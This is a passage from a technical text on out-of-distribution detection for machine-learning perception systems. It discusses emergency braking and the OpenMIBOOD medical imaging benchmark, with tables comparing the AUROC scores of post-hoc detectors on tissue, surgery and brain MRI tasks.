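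How many false alarms a car can tolerate depends on what it does after an alarm. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of emergency braking. A laser can detect that something is ahead but can't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow down. Stopping for everything would be too cautious for normal use. They also point out that the response to a new class can't depend on getting a better label. A backup sensor can help when a camera fails, but it won't enable the network to recognize a new kind of object, such as a camel.

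### Medical images

Medical imaging includes many ordinary classification tasks, so the scores from earlier sections apply without much change. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 post-hoc methods on three such tasks:

| Familiar images and task | Shifted familiar images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue: identify dividing cells and their lookalikes | Other scanners | Other tumours, from humans and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
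| Gallbladder surgery: name the instrument | Surgical smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Brain MRI: healthy or Alzheimer's disease | Another scanner or type of MRI | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | Hearts, abdomens |

The CT scans show the same group of patients as the MRI scans, so the labels still apply. Gutbrod and colleagues still call them near-OOD, because a classifier trained on MRI can't be expected to classify them reliably. They also want detectors to flag the shifted familiar images, whereas OpenOOD's full-spectrum test counts flagging them as an error. They argue that medical training data are often too scarce to make a classifier reliable on a new scanner, so detecting the change may be more useful.

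The table gives AUROCs. The ImageNet column repeats the near-OOD results of Zhang and colleagues, and the others give near and far results.

| Score | ImageNet-1K, near | Tissue | Surgery | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.560 / 0.827 | 0.402 / 0.651 | 0.765 / 0.915 |
| Top softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.559 / 0.809 | 0.502 / 0.325 | 0.535 / 0.785 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.627 / 0.848 | 0.811 / 0.553 | 0.984 / 1.000 |
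| Nearest neighbour | 0.711 | 0.616 / 0.902 | 0.554 / 0.378 | 0.977 / 1.000 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.632 / 0.909 | 0.765 / 0.515 | 0.962 / 1.000 |

The methods rank differently on medical images than on natural ones. Of these five, ASH had the best near result on ImageNet, but it does worse than chance on unfamiliar surgical instruments. The Mahalanobis distance was almost useless on ImageNet, yet it is the best of the five on near tissue images and close behind ViM in the other two near tests. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may keep each class's features closer together, but they leave the exact reasons to further research.

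Output scores fail on surgical images because the classifier is often more confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. When it labels an image "grasper", it gives that label an average probability of 79% for familiar images and 94% for unfamiliar images of robotic instruments.

The classifier very confidently predicts its "no instrument" class for the far-OOD bowel images. According to the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, only ten of the 1,000 images contain an instrument, so this prediction is right for nearly all of them. A monitor meant to catch wrong predictions should therefore accept them, but a monitor that enforces the operating domain should reject them because the system is for gallbladder surgery.

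The multi-layer Mahalanobis ensemble performed best overall, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.807 for ViM in second place. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble had been worse than chance on near images. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its medical results are potentially misleading. Its early layers seem to detect the recording equipment more than the disease. The ensemble separated familiar tissue almost perfectly from a tumour type recorded in another laboratory with another scanner, but did much worse on a tumour type recorded with the same equipment as the familiar tissue.

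The ensemble learned how to weight the layers from validation images that included OOD examples, and Gutbrod and colleagues tuned all the methods on images from the same near-OOD datasets they used for testing. A hospital wouldn't have such examples of an unforeseen disease.

In the surgery videos, the energy score had an AUROC of only 0.24 on images with moderate smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues explain that the smoke often covers only the background, while the classifier relies mainly on the instruments. They expect that smoke would be easier to detect if the classifier were trained to identify organs instead.

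The familiar test sets are too small to validate a threshold. The brain scan set has 181 images, so a measured false-alarm rate of 5% corresponds to nine scans, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 9%. The surgery set has 427 images, but all come from a single operation, and the 251 tissue images come from five slides. A hospital would need familiar images from many more patients to measure how often a monitor with that threshold would raise false alarms in ordinary use.
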